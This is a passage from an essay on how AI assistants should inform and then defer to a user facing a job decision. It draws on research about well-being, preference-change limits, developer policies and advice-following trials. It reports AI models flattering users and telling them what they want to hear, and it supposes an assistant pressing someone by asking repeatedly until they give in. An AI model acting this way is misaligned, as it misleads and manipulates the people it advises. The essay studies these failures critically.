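The assistant then tells Ann that the average gain is about one point out of 100, and that it may be larger for people who care a lot about money and may fade within a few years. It adds that nobody can tell from a study what will happen to her. It should also mention benefits the figure leaves out, such as security. It could then ask her to remember how she felt about her last raise after a month and after two years. Nobody has tested that prompt on raises, but it is similar to the one that improved forecasts about disability.

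Next, the assistant asks again what she expects and which job she wants, and suggests that she sleep on it. If the employer wants an answer by Friday, it can help her ask for another week. Then it acts on her answer. If she still wants the job with the longer work week, it helps her write the acceptance, even if it thinks she is making a mistake.

### When the second answer is no better

An assistant could get a particular answer by repeating a question until the person gives it. If it asked Ann five times whether she was sure, she might refuse the job just to end the conversation. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of such fatigue. In one version of their experiment, participants who had to pay $1 to choose for themselves left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. The assistant should therefore raise the evidence once and ask Ann once more, unless she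 wants to discuss it further.

An assistant also has to choose how to word the facts, and there may be no neutral wording. The raise sounds trivial when described as "one point out of 100" and worth having when described as "more than a fifth of what people gain from getting married", although both phrases are based on the same survey figures. The assistant could give Ann both descriptions and add the comparison that matters most to her, which is the three points she expects to lose by working longer hours.

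Ann's view may also drift back. In the 2026 experiment, only a little over a third of the change in beliefs remained after a month. If she lowers her estimate from six points to one and then forgets as much as the participants did, a month later she will expect about four points and will again accept hours that take away three. Forgetting, rather than reflection, would have changed her mind back. The assistant can check for this by asking what gain she now expects. If she says four, it can reasonably remind her. If she says one and wants the job anyway, she has some other reason, and the assistant should help her.

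Many assistants have the more basic fault of telling people what they want to hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models gave more flattering advice than people did. If Ann writes that she is thrilled about the offer, such a model may congratulate her and never mention the evidence. Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers there can reduce this tendency, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

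### A rule against making beliefs worse

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people's preferences change as they use AI systems, so a system can't simply find out what someone wants and provide it. They propose limits on how a system may change people. One concerns factual errors that shape preferences:

expected error at the next step ≤ error now

Ann's estimate of six points is five too high. A job site would break the rule if it raised her estimate to seven by showing her only stories of people whose raises had transformed their lives. An assistant would keep the rule whether it lowered her estimate to four or said nothing. Kanwal and Tran intend the rule as a minimum, and say that a system may also help reduce errors where there is reliable evidence.

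The rule depends on who decides what counts as an error. Developers who believed in the $75,000 plateau would have recorded an improvement each time their system persuaded a well-paid person that more money couldn't lift her mood. Kanwal and Tran recognise that such judgments can be uncertain and advise caution. The rule is also awkward when people forget. Ann's error grows as her estimate drifts from one point back towards four, so a system that followed the rule literally would have to keep reminding her.

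Two of their other limits deal with reflection more directly. A person should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it, and a system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly. The first limit would not be enough on its own, because a system could turn Ann into someone who loves long hours and then win her approval. But the second could also interfere with honest information. When Ann learns the truth about raises, she may go from wanting the job to refusing it in one evening. Kanwal and Tran's definition of preferences includes goals that people pursue as a means to something else, so her reversal might look like a large and sudden change in preferences. It would be better to limit how far a system may change w and m, which belong to Ann, and to let b change as fast as the evidence warrants.

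### What developers ask of their models

Two large AI companies have published policies that come close to informing people and then deferring to them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect her decision.

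Under either policy, an assistant could tell Ann about the evidence and then help her take the job. If she asks only for help with a covering letter, the right response is less clear, because she might welcome the information or find it intrusive. *AI for decision advice*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that assistants should speak up more when a lot is at stake. It compares ideal answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and finds that the models often began a detailed analysis without asking whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way. A change of job seems important enough to justify one unrequested question about what she wants the money for.

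Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that models follow it. When a study in *Science* reported that leading models were too agreeable, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on the problem, according to Fortune (2026).

### Does following AI advice help?

People seem to act on what AI assistants tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests people said yes quite easily.

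People who had discussed their careers were a little less likely to follow the advice than those who had discussed their health (65% against 73%). But people weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake. Even when the advice was hard to reverse, took a lot of time or had serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it. An assistant that gave Ann poor evidence about raises could therefore do real harm.

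Some evidence suggests that people notice bad reasons. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when it was poorly justified. This protects Ann from an assistant that argues badly, but gives her less protection from one that argues well from an outdated study.

The advice in the British trial did not make people's lives noticeably better. People who discussed a problem felt worse for a while, and in the longer run their well-being was no different from that of people who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported higher well-being, and followed the advice slightly more often, when the model had personal information about them. This gives some support for asking Ann what she wants the money for before advising her.

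The trial can't show that following advice is useless, because the researchers randomised the conversations, not whether people acted on them. A chat about hobbies may also do people some good. Two or three weeks is too short to judge a change of job, since Ann might not have started the new one by then.

Asking people how they feel right after a conversation would be even less informative. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which some people talked to a model that tried to build a relationship with them and others talked to one that avoided doing so. The relationship-seeking model improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and long-term well-being did not improve. If developers trained an assistant on how Ann felt when the conversation ended, it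 would learn to congratulate her on the raise. To find out whether its advice had helped, they would have to ask her again after a year or two in the job she chose.
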